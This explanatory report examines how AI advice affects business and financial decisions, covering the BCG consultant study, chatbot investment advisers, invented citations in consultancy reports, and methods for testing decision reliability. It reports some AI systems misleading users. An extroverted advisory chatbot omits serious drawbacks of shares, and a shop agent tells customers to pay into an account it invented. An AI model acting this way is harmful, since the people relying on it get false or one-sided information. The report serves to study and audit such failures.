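Nobody told the models in the other experiments to promote a wrong answer. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an article in *Organization Science*, reports on 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) who used GPT-4 as it was in April 2023. The results therefore describe a model now far out of date, and a current one might solve the problem that GPT-4 failed to solve.

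The "frontier" in the title is the boundary between tasks a model does well and tasks it does badly. It is jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides. The researchers designed one set of tasks to lie inside GPT-4's frontier and one problem to lie outside it, and tested both in advance. For each, some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short training course in using it.

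The inside tasks were 18 steps in developing a new shoe, from listing ideas to drafting a press release. In the outside problem, consultants advised a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most growth potential. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but the interview notes contained details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to miss them.

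| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside tasks: average grade, 1 to 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Outside problem: right recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Outside problem: grade for coherence, 1 to 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Outside problem: time spent | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

On the inside tasks, consultants with GPT-4 worked faster and produced better work. On the outside problem, the two GPT-4 groups combined gave the right recommendation 19 percentage points less often than the group without AI, a relative drop of about 23%.

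The grades for coherence, by contrast, were higher with AI. Other BCG consultants and business students graded how clear, persuasive and well supported each recommendation was. They didn't know the right answer, so they were in much the same position as a client. Among consultants who got the answer wrong, those without AI averaged 5.3, and having GPT-4 raised that by roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points, to about 7. That was higher than the average for consultants who got the answer right without AI, which was just under 6.

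So a client who picked the better-argued of two recommendations would often have picked a wrong one written with GPT-4 over a right one written without it. The comparison is rough, because only about 20 consultants in the group without AI got the answer wrong. But the main result doesn't depend on that small group, since coherence rose by at least a point in both GPT-4 groups while correctness fell.

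Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, who work at BCG's research institute and took part in the project, add that many participants found GPT-4's reasoning very convincing, even though the model had produced its recommendation first and its reasons afterwards. The training covered the model's limitations, yet the consultants who received it did worse (60%) than those who had GPT-4 alone (71%). Candelon and colleagues suspect that the training made people overconfident. The gap could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the warning helped.

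In the shoe project, copying GPT-4's draft was close to the best policy. Consultants who changed the draft usually made it worse, and they fell about 17 percentile points in the quality ranking for every 10% by which their text departed from it. On the brand problem, however, copying the model's answer led to the wrong recommendation.

The researchers looked for a problem that GPT-4 would get wrong and used only one. A different problem could have given a number much larger or smaller than 19 points, so the result does not estimate how much harm GPT-4 did to consulting in general.

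### An adviser that misunderstands the client

A model with a lot of information about shares may still recommend the wrong ones if it misidentifies what the client wants. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* with 64 people at a university, 60 of whom remained in the analysis. Each person played an investor from a short written story, such as a cautious planner who likes regular dividends. Participants answered questions about the investor's preferences from a chatbot based on Llama-3.1 8B, a small Meta model, and then discussed four shares with it, one at a time.

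Participants then ranked the four shares by how much they wanted to invest in each. A financial expert had already scored every share by how many of the investor's three preferences it met. The researchers compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which for four shares without ties is

1 − D/10

where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed ones −1. A participant who puts the expert's first choice third and otherwise keeps the expert's order scores 0.4.

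| Chatbot | All participants | Chatbot had understood most preferences | Chatbot had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the investor | 0.11 | – | – |
| Personalised | 0.31 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| Personalised, extroverted style | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.29 |
| Personalised, conscientious style | 0.26 | 0.37 | −0.03 |

Personalised advice helped when the chatbot had correctly identified the investor's preferences. When it hadn't, participants' rankings tended to correlate negatively with the expert's, so these participants did worse than those whose chatbot had no information about them. Some errors arose because participants confused terms such as "growth" and "value" shares. In other cases, the chatbot recorded preferences that contradicted what the participant had told it.

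The scores may also be negative because the four shares of one of the three fictional investors were harder to rank. The chatbots captured only 53% of the preferences of this investor, a risk-taker who looks for undervalued companies, while a human expert captured 89%. Most of the failed conversations were therefore probably about this investor.

Participants could hardly tell the good chatbots from the bad ones. They rated the personalised chatbot and the uninformed one nearly the same for trust, usefulness and even understanding their needs. When they compared the two styles, they were more willing to use the extroverted chatbot again (5.46 against 4.89 on a seven-point scale), although its advice scored lower. When both chatbots had understood the investor, participants also felt more comfortable relying on the extroverted one.

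Takayanagi and colleagues report that the extroverted chatbot used more positive words and fewer negative or uncertain ones, and left out serious drawbacks of the shares. This fits the finding that people trust answers more when they express no doubt. An adviser's cheerful tone can also change the content of the advice, and a client who hears only the advantages has less information to compare.

The experiment had only 31 people, who ranked four shares each, so the difference in advice between the two styles (0.26 against 0.12) may well be due to chance. The researchers report no test of this. The finding that people failed to notice differences in quality is better supported than the finding that they preferred the worse adviser.

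### Executives and Nvidia's share price

Business experience doesn't necessarily make people better at handling a model's advice. In an experiment by Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research*, nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price. According to Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, they first saw a chart of recent prices and privately forecast the price one month ahead. Half then discussed the share in small groups, while the others consulted ChatGPT and weren't allowed to talk to anyone. Afterwards, everyone made a second forecast.

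The ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by about $5.11 on average, and the discussion groups lowered theirs by about $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, while discussion had made forecasts more accurate. Consulting ChatGPT also led people to give more forecasts with decimals, which the researchers treat as a sign of overconfidence.

The result for accuracy depends on a single price. If both groups had started with an average forecast of $140, the averages after the advice would have been $145.11 for the ChatGPT users and $137.80 for the discussion groups. The ChatGPT users' average would have been more accurate if the final price was above about $141.50, and the discussion groups' average if it was below. Nearly 300 people are enough to show that the two kinds of advice pushed opinions in opposite directions, but the experiment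 would need many shares and many months to show which kind makes forecasts more accurate.

Using decimals as a measure of overconfidence is also doubtful, because people may have copied a precise number from ChatGPT. Çelebi notes that the version participants used had no live market data, which many current systems can look up. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT extended the past rise into the future and that people in the discussion groups restrained one another's optimism. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, because participants either used ChatGPT alone or talked to one another without it. The harm could come from the model's advice or from the lack of anyone to object to it. The researchers recommend combining AI with group discussion, but none of their participants did both.

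### Advice on saving for life

The best evidence that a model's financial advice could help people comes from a simulation. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) simulated households that followed such advice for life. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) describes the method. The researchers had 1,000 people write prompts that explained their situation and asked how much to save and how to invest. They then simulated people from age 22 to 90, with job losses and changing markets. For each simulated person, they gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash prompts from people in similar situations and had the simulated person do what the model advised.

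The models' advice mostly matched economics textbooks. It was to save during working years, hold diversified share funds and move towards safer assets after about 45. Most simulated people over 30 built up a useful reserve, and many had more than $1 million by retirement. The answers also covered matters that users had left out. Liquidity, which is how quickly savings can be turned into cash, appeared in only 6% of the prompts but 83% of the answers.

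However, the models were poor at adjusting spending after a loss of income and let portfolios drift instead of rebalancing them. *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) reports that they also told retired people to draw on their savings too slowly, often by following the rule of thumb that 3% to 4% a year is safe.

About 40% of the people who wrote the prompts had less than $10,000 in savings. The difference between that and $1 million doesn't measure the benefit of asking a model, because the simulated people followed every recommendation for decades. Real people may ignore the advice or give up after a bad year in the market. Choukhmane told MIT Sloan that little is known about whether people act on it. The study shows that the advice is largely sound, but doesn't test whether it would persuade anyone to save differently.

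### Who gains and who loses

Whether advice helps depends on how well a person would have chosen without it. Suppose that someone would choose correctly with probability b, that the adviser recommends the right option with probability a, and that the person follows right and wrong advice equally often, with probability f. Advice then changes the chance of a correct choice by

f × (a − b)

People gain from following advice if the adviser is right more often than they would be on their own, and lose if it is right less often. They follow a more persuasive adviser more often, which makes the gain or loss larger.

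In the fund experiment, the two groups of investors differed greatly in how well they chose without advice. Fund B, which had the lower management fee, was the right choice for people investing 67 units or more, and 87.7% of them chose it. Fund A was the right choice for those investing less, but only 28.1% of them chose it. Many people in both groups probably just picked the fund with the lower management fee, a familiar rule that gave the right answer only for the larger investments.

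The middle columns of the next table show the share of people who chose the better fund. The last column, calculated from those figures, shows what share of the neutral chatbot's recommendations would have to be right for it to do as much good as harm.

| Amount invested | No advice | Chatbot promoting the better fund | Chatbot promoting the worse fund | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 66 units | 28.1% | 74.4% | 15.8% | 21% |
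| 67 to 100 units | 87.7% | 95.0% | 48.4% | 84% |
| All investors | 63.7% | 87.2% | 34.4% | 55% |

A chatbot that recommended the better fund 80% of the time would have greatly helped investors with small amounts but harmed those with large amounts. Investors with large amounts scored higher on financial literacy on average, but their knowledge helped them little against bad advice. Just over half of them chose the dominated fund when the chatbot promoted it.

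The consultants fit the same pattern. On the brand problem, 84% of them found the right answer alone, so a model that tended to miss it could only make them worse. On the shoe project, GPT-4 wrote better drafts than most of them did, and the weaker consultants gained most. Candelon and colleagues put the improvement at 43% for consultants who scored low on a first task done without AI and 17% for those who scored highest. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* cites a similar result by Choi and Schwarcz, who found that AI help greatly improved the weakest students' performance on law exams and made the strongest students do worse.

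Small-business owners in Kenya showed the opposite pattern. In an experiment by Otis and colleagues, which *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* summarises, access to AI advice had no effect on average. Entrepreneurs who were already doing well benefited, but those doing badly tended to fare worse when they followed the advice. If all had received equally good advice, the weaker ones should have gained more.

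A likely reason for the difference is that nobody gave the entrepreneurs a defined task. A consultant or law student can paste the assigned task into the model, but the owner of a struggling shop has to work out what to ask, describe the business accurately and choose which suggestion is worth paying for. A weak manager may do all of this badly, in which case a and f depend on the person as well as the model. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* doesn't report what the entrepreneurs asked, so this is a guess.

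The household simulation partly supports this. Given the same income and returns, prompts written by people with low financial literacy led to about 4% less wealth at age 60 than prompts written by people with high financial literacy. For people who had never asked AI for financial guidance, the shortfall was nearly 6%. Blumberg explains that people with lower financial literacy told the model less about their situation and got less personalized advice.

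Prompts by women also led to about 4% less wealth than prompts by men, mainly because the models recommended fewer shares. Choukhmane and colleagues attribute two thirds of the difference in recommended shares to how men and women wrote their prompts, and the rest to how the models responded to the stated gender in otherwise identical prompts. Lower average wealth doesn't prove that the advice was worse, because a portfolio with fewer shares is less risky, which some people prefer. But a woman who gave the same information as a man would have no way of noticing that the model had recommended something different.

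When the researchers added detailed instructions based on economic theory, along with assumptions about the person's finances and the wider economy, the models gave better advice on saving and spending and relied less on rules of thumb. The models' advice on rebalancing a portfolio didn't improve, according to MIT Sloan.

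## How invented facts have entered business documents

In an experiment, the researchers know which advice is wrong because they set the problem. When a company uses a model for its own work, often nobody knows which statements are wrong, and an invented fact is discovered only if somebody looks it up. Letters, news reports and emails released under freedom-of-information law show, for a few cases, where the false statement came from, who could have stopped it and what happened afterwards.

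### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The department wanted to know whether the software followed the law, so a large part of the work was analysing code.

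Deloitte described its use of AI in a letter that the Department of Finance later released. The employment department had agreed that a ChatGPT-based tool could help with the code. At the end of the review, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house system built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, for what the letter calls publishing tasks. The team used them to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format" the citations, working from a list of sources, the draft citations and a style guide.

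Completing a citation, unlike formatting one, means supplying missing details. A model without the year or page number can leave a gap or invent something plausible, as Li and Liu's fine-tuned models did when a financial passage contained no cash flow. Deloitte's letter doesn't specify which instruction produced which error, but this is a likely source of the false details.

The report, dated 4 July 2025, cited a book about administrative justice in the welfare state that the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, its supposed author, never wrote. Six footnotes cited the book, each with a different page range. Another book attributed to Crawford didn't exist, and neither did an article attributed to Carolyn Adams. The report also quoted two sentences by "Justice Davis" from paragraphs 25 and 26 of the orders in the court case. The judge's name is Davies, the orders have no such paragraphs, and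 the quotation appears nowhere in them.

Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show what the various checks looked for.

| When (2025) | Who checked | What they checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 4 July | Deloitte's team | The models' output | Corrected some errors and missed others |
| 1 July | The department | Links and page numbers | Listed 12 formatting problems |
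| By 22 August | A welfare academic and a journalist | Whether the cited works existed | Found the invented books and article |
| 22 August | Deloitte | The sources named by the journalist | Said that only footnotes and the reference list contained errors |
| By 27 August | The journalist | The court case | Found the invented quotation |
| After 22 August | The department | Every footnote | Marked dozens of entries for review, some for trivial reasons |

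The department's list of 1 July includes a broken link in footnote 47. In the published report, footnote 48 cites Crawford's non-existent book. That citation had no link, so a check for broken links couldn't have caught it. (The emails don't establish whether the false title was already in the draft.)

The journalist worked for the *Australian Financial Review*, and Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) credits Christopher Rudge with identifying the errors as hallucinations. Deloitte first planned to tell the press that "a few titles did not fully match" their sources, but its corrections went further. It replaced all six citations of the invented book with citations of one real chapter that Crawford had co-written. It replaced the invented article about choice and responsibility in social security with a real one by Adams about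 the structure of the information commissioner's office. This mismatch in subject suggests that somebody looked for a real work to attach to an existing sentence, rather than recovering the sentence's original source.

Deloitte told the finance department that it had informed its client of the cause. In a letter of 8 September, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replied that nobody had told it the cause was generative AI. It asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract. A corrected report appeared on 3 October, which Region noted was just before a long weekend. Eleven days later, Deloitte (2025) apologised in a letter from its chief executive, admitting that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The team had received training on the limits of these tools and on checking their output against the sources.

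No government decision is known to have changed because of the false references. Deloitte maintains that the corrections didn't affect its findings or recommendations. It has an interest in saying so, though the claim is plausible for findings that came from the code. The claim is less reassuring about the legal passages, because if a firm can replace several of its authorities without changing any conclusion, those authorities gave the conclusions little support.

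A similar problem had appeared in Canada by November 2025. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a healthcare report, written by Deloitte for a provincial government, that cited several fake studies and attributed them to real researchers.

### KPMG's report on AI agents

KPMG International, which coordinates the consultancy's national firms, released *Total Experience* in October 2025. Nobody had commissioned the report. It presented KPMG's annual study of customer experience, with examples of companies using AI agents. KPMG firms in several countries distributed it with their own contact details. Such "thought leadership" is meant to attract clients, in this case for advice on adopting AI.

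GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, a series of investigations into consulting reports, examined all 45 citations. GPTZero sells a tool for finding false citations and recommends it at the end of the article, so it profits from alarm about them. But it published its verdict on each citation and the likely source, so readers can check its work.

GPTZero counted five citations as accurate and 16 as hallucinated. It was unsure about 12 and couldn't identify a source for the remaining 12. "Hallucinated" means something milder here than in the Deloitte case. GPTZero found a likely real source for all 16, but each citation had the wrong title, and most also had the wrong author or date. One named BNP Paribas as the author of an article about the bank.

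GPTZero also judged whether each source it could identify supported the example that cited it. Its two sets of verdicts combine as follows.

| Verdict on the citation | Source supports the example | Partly supports it | Doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure (12) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucinated (16) | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The accuracy of a citation was a poor guide to the truth of the claim. Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported what KPMG had written, while six of the 16 hallucinated ones did. The numbers are small and some verdicts are debatable. For example, GPTZero marked one source as giving only partial support because a human researcher would be unlikely to choose such a poor one, which is an objection to the source's quality rather than to whether it supports the claim. Still, someone who only checked that each cited page existed would have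 missed some of the worst errors.

The false examples mostly exaggerated something real. KPMG's report described AI agents running household appliances and car chargers at the Austrian energy company Verbund. The likely source is a press release about Verbund's investment in a Swedish start-up, which mentions neither agents nor appliances. For the railway company JR East, KPMG's report cited a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI. In the source for the Dutch telecoms company KPN, the "agents" are human employees.

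The *Financial Times* then asked some of the organisations concerned. *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*, the newspaper's article as republished by Swissinfo, reports that the bank UBS called KPMG's description of the bank's AI agents "factually incorrect". Swiss Federal Railways said the claim about it was "not accurate", and Transport for London called the claim about it "misleading". A spokesperson for NHS Greater Manchester said that KPMG's account of agents triaging patients didn't really match the press release it was based on, which was about a tool for diagnosing lung cancer. These replies are better evidence than GPTZero's analysis because the organisations know what software they use. GPTZero had classed the citation about UBS as one of five accurate ones.

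KPMG hasn't explained at what stage of the work someone used a model. GPTZero suspects that someone asked a research tool for companies using agentic AI in each market, and that the tool supplied them whether or not they existed. It bases this on the consistency of the errors, since a person would be unlikely to paraphrase nearly every title, and on its own AI detector, which is weaker evidence. KPMG said it expects staff to validate content and verify sources, but didn't say whether anyone had done so for this report.

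KPMG withdrew the report from some of its websites in June 2026, about eight months after publication. The report had no client, so there was no fee to refund, and no decision is known to have changed because of it. A manager could have decided to buy agents for compliance after reading that UBS already used them, but this would be very hard to detect from outside.

Other large firms have had similar trouble. EY retracted a study in May 2026. *PwC published 'thought leadership' reports marred by AI hallucinations* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes reports meant to win consulting work in the Middle East. *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026) reports an accusation that the research contained up to 15 fictitious citations and case studies.

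### Cases in which somebody acted

People have acted on some invented facts. In January 2026, tourists went looking for hot springs near Weldborough, a small town in Tasmania that has none. The recommendation came from an AI-generated blog post on a tour company's website, according to *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs* (Ralphs, 2026). The owner, Scott Hennessey, had outsourced the marketing. He told the broadcaster ABC that he normally reviewed each post, but this one went out while he was abroad.

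The New Daily (2026) wrote that hundreds of tourists were reportedly traveling to the remote town for the hot spring, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1409* says only that tourists "allegedly traveled" there. The number is therefore uncertain, but the tourists' decision is easier to interpret than most business decisions, because they wouldn't make the trip unless they believed the hot spring existed.

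In India, two High Courts overturned official tax decisions that cited nonexistent judgments. LiveLaw's *AI-Generated Case Laws In Tax Order* (2026) reports that the Gujarat High Court quashed an order in a goods and services tax case because the tax officer had relied exclusively on AI-generated case law. Some of the judgments didn't exist, and according to Taxo, the others didn't support the officer's conclusion. The officer apologised to the court in August 2026. In Delhi, an employees' pension organisation challenged a February 2026 tax appeal decision that cited six nonexistent judgments. TaxGuru's *Delhi HC Sets Aside CIT(A) Order for Relying on Hallucinated Judicial Citations* (2026) reports that the High Court set the decision aside.

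In both cases, a taxpayer received an unfavourable decision based on invented law and had to go to court to have it set aside. The inventions may not have caused the decisions, because an official may first decide against a taxpayer and then ask a model for judgments to cite. In that case, the outcome would have been the same without the model.

The American law firm Sullivan & Cromwell submitted a court filing containing AI hallucinations, with no known effect on a ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026) describes the firm's apology for the filing, an emergency motion in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings. The firm's standard review had missed the errors, according to Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*. Opposing lawyers pointed them out, and the firm apologized nine days after the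 filing. The corrections covered six documents and more than 20 paragraphs of one motion, 9fin reports.

Opposing lawyers had a strong reason to look up every citation, because an error would help their client. KPMG's readers had no such reason, which may explain much of the difference between nine days and eight months.

### From the request to the reader

The cases are similar, although only Deloitte has explained in detail where it used a model. The work begins with a request for something finished, such as a complete set of citations, an example for every country or a blog post about things to see. Any missing fact then looks like a fault. Models already tend to answer when they should abstain, and requests like these add to that tendency.

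The model supplies specific details, such as page ranges, paragraph numbers and the names of real researchers, that make a reference look as if somebody had consulted the book. A human author who invented six different page ranges for one imaginary book would be committing fraud, so a reviewer who trusts a colleague has little reason to suspect it. The false claims about AI agents were plausible because the companies were real and did use some kind of AI.

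A reviewer then reads the document for its argument, layout or tone. Readers tend to check less when a text is easy to read, but a simpler explanation for why sources go unchecked is that checking them is slow. Deloitte's report had 141 footnotes, which would take almost 12 hours to check at five minutes each, and the department's timetable allowed two days for comments.

A sample would have been much quicker. At least eight of the 141 footnotes cited the two invented books or the invented article. If a reviewer had looked up 20 footnotes at random, the chance of hitting at least one of the eight would have been

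1 − (121/141 × 120/140 × … × 114/134) ≈ 72%

for less than two hours' work. A sample of 20 would be much less likely to find a single invented quotation, so the most important claims need checking individually. The KPMG case shows that the reviewer also has to read the source. UBS's supposed agents came with a reference to a real article.

Sometimes no one reviews what the model writes. The hot springs post went out while the owner was away, and for a time an agent in Anthropic's office shop told customers to send payments to an account it had invented.

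Finally, other people reuse the document. GPTZero began its series by investigating an EY Canada report on fraud in loyalty programmes, and traced one of its citations to a post on Financial IT, a small British website. The post cited a McKinsey report on loyalty economics that doesn't exist. Six months later, the same citation appeared word for word in EY's list of sources. An article in the *Canberra Times* mentioned EY's report and ran in more than 60 other Australian newspapers. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity also drew on EY's report in their answers.

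A reader looking for confirmation could then find a consultancy, a newspaper and a chatbot that seemed to agree, although all three depended on one report. Some of EY's figures were also inconsistent. On one page, EY valued all the world's loyalty points at $200 billion and said up to half of them were unused. On another, it valued the unused points alone at $200 billion, which would make the total at least $400 billion.

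Reuse also makes search less effective against hallucination, because a model can find an invented claim on a well-known firm's website and repeat it. KPMG withdrew its report, but that won't remove the claims from the trade publications and the Czech newspaper that covered it, or from the answers of any chatbot that cites them.

### What incident counts leave out

Two public registers collect cases like these, the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Both cover many kinds of harm from AI, so neither total is a count of hallucinations in business documents. An entry also adds little evidence if it repeats an existing report. For example, the OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026) takes its main figure, five accurate citations out of 45, from GPTZero. Its summary, labelled "AI generated",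 describes the citations and case studies as mostly fabricated or misattributed, whereas GPTZero estimated that around half of the claims were fabricated or misattributed.

The known cases are a very selective sample. Suppose that 1,000 published reports contain an invented fact, that someone notices it in 5% of them, and that one in five of those discoveries becomes public. A register of public cases would contain 10. If better tools doubled the share of errors that people notice, it would contain 20, and the problem would look twice as bad even though the number of reports with invented facts had not changed.

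Both shares depend on the type of document. Anyone can look up the sources cited in a public report, but the readers of a private memo may never doubt an invented figure in it. Errors by large firms are also more newsworthy. The type of error matters even more, because it is easy to prove that a cited book doesn't exist. If a manager chooses Northgate because a memo misread its delivery records, the company may never find out that Halden would have been better, and the mistake won't appear in any register. Published cases are therefore mostly about false references, which aren't necessarily the errors that lose companies the most money.

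GPTZero's interests affect the sample as well. It set up an automated search of public reports from major consulting firms and chose to release the results one report at a time, which partly explains the steady run of news stories in 2026. Consultancies have published hundreds of such papers on AI, and we can't calculate an error rate from a handful of bad ones without knowing how many GPTZero searched. Its tool also flags any citation it can't verify online, so the number of flags would overstate the number of invented ones. GPTZero had a person check the results for EY and KPMG, and the denials from UBS and the others show that it found real errors. Its incentive to publicise them is a better reason to doubt claims about how common they are than to doubt the individual cases.

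### Cost estimates

The cost of even one well-documented case depends on what one counts. The Deloitte contract was worth about A$440,000, but the refund was less than a quarter of that. The refund also only moved money from Deloitte to the government, whereas the staff time spent checking every footnote, preparing a new version and answering questions was a real cost to both. Neither has published a figure for that time.

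Surveys can reach private documents that no outsider sees. The best-known one is about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to move a task forward. In September 2025, researchers from the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University reported in *Harvard Business Review* on 1,150 full-time American employees. About 40% said they had received workslop in the previous month, and they put the time spent on each instance at just under two hours. From their salaries, the researchers estimated a cost of $186 a month for each affected employee. For a company with 10,000 employees, 41% of them affected, that comes to

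10,000 × 0.41 × $186 × 12 ≈ $9.2 million a year

The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are respondents' impressions. Recipients usually can't tell for certain whether a colleague used AI, and people are poor at estimating how long an annoyance took. Colleagues also sent one another useless documents before ChatGPT existed, so some of the cost would remain without it. The estimate doesn't subtract any time that AI saved elsewhere. BetterUp sells coaching to employers, so it has a commercial interest in problems at work. The survey is reasonable evidence that many employees are dissatisfied with AI-written work from colleagues, but it doesn't measure the cost of hallucinations. Workslop can be true but useless, and invented facts can appear in work that the recipient accepts, as Deloitte's invented references did in a report that its client initially accepted.

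A much larger figure, $67.4 billion in global business losses from hallucinations in 2024, circulates in articles and on the websites of companies that sell AI safeguards. It is usually credited to AllAboutAI, a website that reviews AI tools. The claim circulates without a definition of a loss, a sample of companies or a calculation, so readers have no method to assess, even though the three significant figures suggest a careful measurement. Crediting the figure to AllAboutAI gives it no more support than EY gave the non-existent McKinsey report by listing it as a source.

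It would take more than a million refunds the size of Deloitte's, which CFO Dive converts to about US$63,000, to reach $67.4 billion. This doesn't prove the number too high, since most losses never lead to a refund and many companies won't know about their losses. The true figure could be lower or higher. Estimating it would require taking a random sample of business decisions made with a model, checking the facts behind them, and working out what each company would have done with the correct ones.

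## Measuring decision reliability separately from prose

Checking a random sample of real business decisions would be expensive, but a company can run a smaller test before it relies on a model. The test uses decisions whose best answers the company already knows. The company checks the model's choices against those answers before assessing the writing, because good writing can make a bad choice look sound.

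1. Write down the decision, the options and the best answer before anyone sees the model's text.
2. Have the model state its choice separately, and score that choice without reading the explanation.
3. Check each factual claim in the explanation against a source.
4. Run every case several times.
5. Reword the case without changing its content.
6. Change one fact that should alter the choice and, in a separate test, one that shouldn't.
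7. Allow the model to decline or to refer the case to a person, and tell it what an error costs.
8. Grade the writing, preferably with graders who took no part in the earlier steps.

### Scoring the choice against a known answer

Suppose the purchasing manager needs 500 deliveries of brackets. Northgate charges $900 per delivery and is late 6% of the time. Halden charges $960 and is late 2% of the time. A late delivery stops the assembly line, which costs $2,000. The expected cost of a delivery is

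price + share of late deliveries × cost of a late delivery

This comes to $1,020 for Northgate and $1,000 for Halden, so Halden is the best answer. Choosing Northgate has a regret of $20 per delivery, or $10,000 for the whole order.

A grader who reads the memo first may accept its reasoning and adjust the answer to fit. Writing the answer down first also shows whether the company knows what it wants. Halden is better only if a late delivery costs more than $1,500, so two managers who disagree about that cost have to settle it before they can call a recommendation right or wrong.

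The model can then name its chosen supplier on a separate line, and the scorer sees only that line. For an agent, the scorer looks at what the agent did. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents this way, with another language model playing the customer. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for cheaper versions. If the shop can do only one of these, the customer prefers whichever saves more money but wants to hear both amounts. Whatever its tone, the agent passes only if the return is the sole change to the shop's database and its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

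This kind of scoring can miss a broken rule. If an agent issues the return without asking the customer to confirm it, the agent violates the shop's policy but still passes. A company should therefore list the forbidden steps in advance and check the agent's log for them.

Scoring only the choice also avoids giving a model credit for good reasoning it didn't follow. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify other models' wrong answers to simple questions. It attributed 132 of them, mostly from small models, to errors in carrying out a simple text procedure. In 42 of the 132, the answering model worked out the right result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

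Answer keys can be wrong too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. The official answer was incorrect or physically impossible in 16 of them. An earlier review of τ-bench found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore used only the other 26, and found that agents scored much better on these than on the full set. The agents' confidence also matched their results better, because agents that were confident and right no longer counted as overconfident.

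When a strong model's answer differs from the answer key, evaluators should recheck the key. They should also recheck some cases where the two match, since otherwise every correction will favour the model.

### Checking the facts

The checker splits the memo into single claims and compares each with the delivery records, the offers or another source. The KPMG report showed that confirming a cited page exists isn't enough. The checker also needs a list, written in advance, of facts a good memo must mention, so that omissions count too.

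If the memo contains a false fact and recommends the wrong supplier, the false fact may not be the cause. To check, the tester can correct the fact in the prompt and run the case again several times. If the model now mostly picks Halden, the false fact was probably the cause. If it still picks Northgate, something else caused the error. A right choice based on a false fact also needs attention.

### Repeated success

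A single run shows what a model can do, but a company that automates its orders needs the model to get them right every time. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure for this called pass^k, the chance that all of k runs of the same task succeed. If a model succeeds 90% of the time and the runs are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is

0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

Software developers often use a different measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. If each run has a 90% chance of success, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is almost 100%. This measure is useful when a program can test all eight answers and keep one that works, but not for purchase orders, because a buyer can't place eight and keep only the best.

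The 43% figure holds only if every task has the same 90% chance of success. A model that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is 90%. Real models are somewhere in between. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single run. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded eight times in a row on only 2% of them, but the actual figure was about 25%. It was therefore dependable on some tasks and poor on others, and a company that knew which tasks it did dependably could have given it only those.

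To estimate pass^k from n runs with c successes, Yao and colleagues calculate

(number of ways to pick k of the c successes) / (number of ways to pick k of the n runs)

and average the result over all tasks. With nine successes in ten runs and k = 8, this gives 9/45, or 20%. A random pick of eight runs leaves out the one failure only 20% of the time. The figure for a single task is very rough, so the average needs many tasks.

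Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency differently. They score each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 when all runs have the same result and 0 when half succeed. A model that fails every time also scores 1, so a buyer needs to see its accuracy as well.

Repeating the same decisions doesn't replace testing a variety of them. Ten runs on each of 20 decisions give 200 results but cover only 20 decisions. Even a model that makes no errors on 60 different decisions could have a true error rate of nearly 5%.

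### Simple questions, sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* combines repeated runs with changes to the question. Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. They ran each question six times on 18 models and estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each question in a group four times.

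| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
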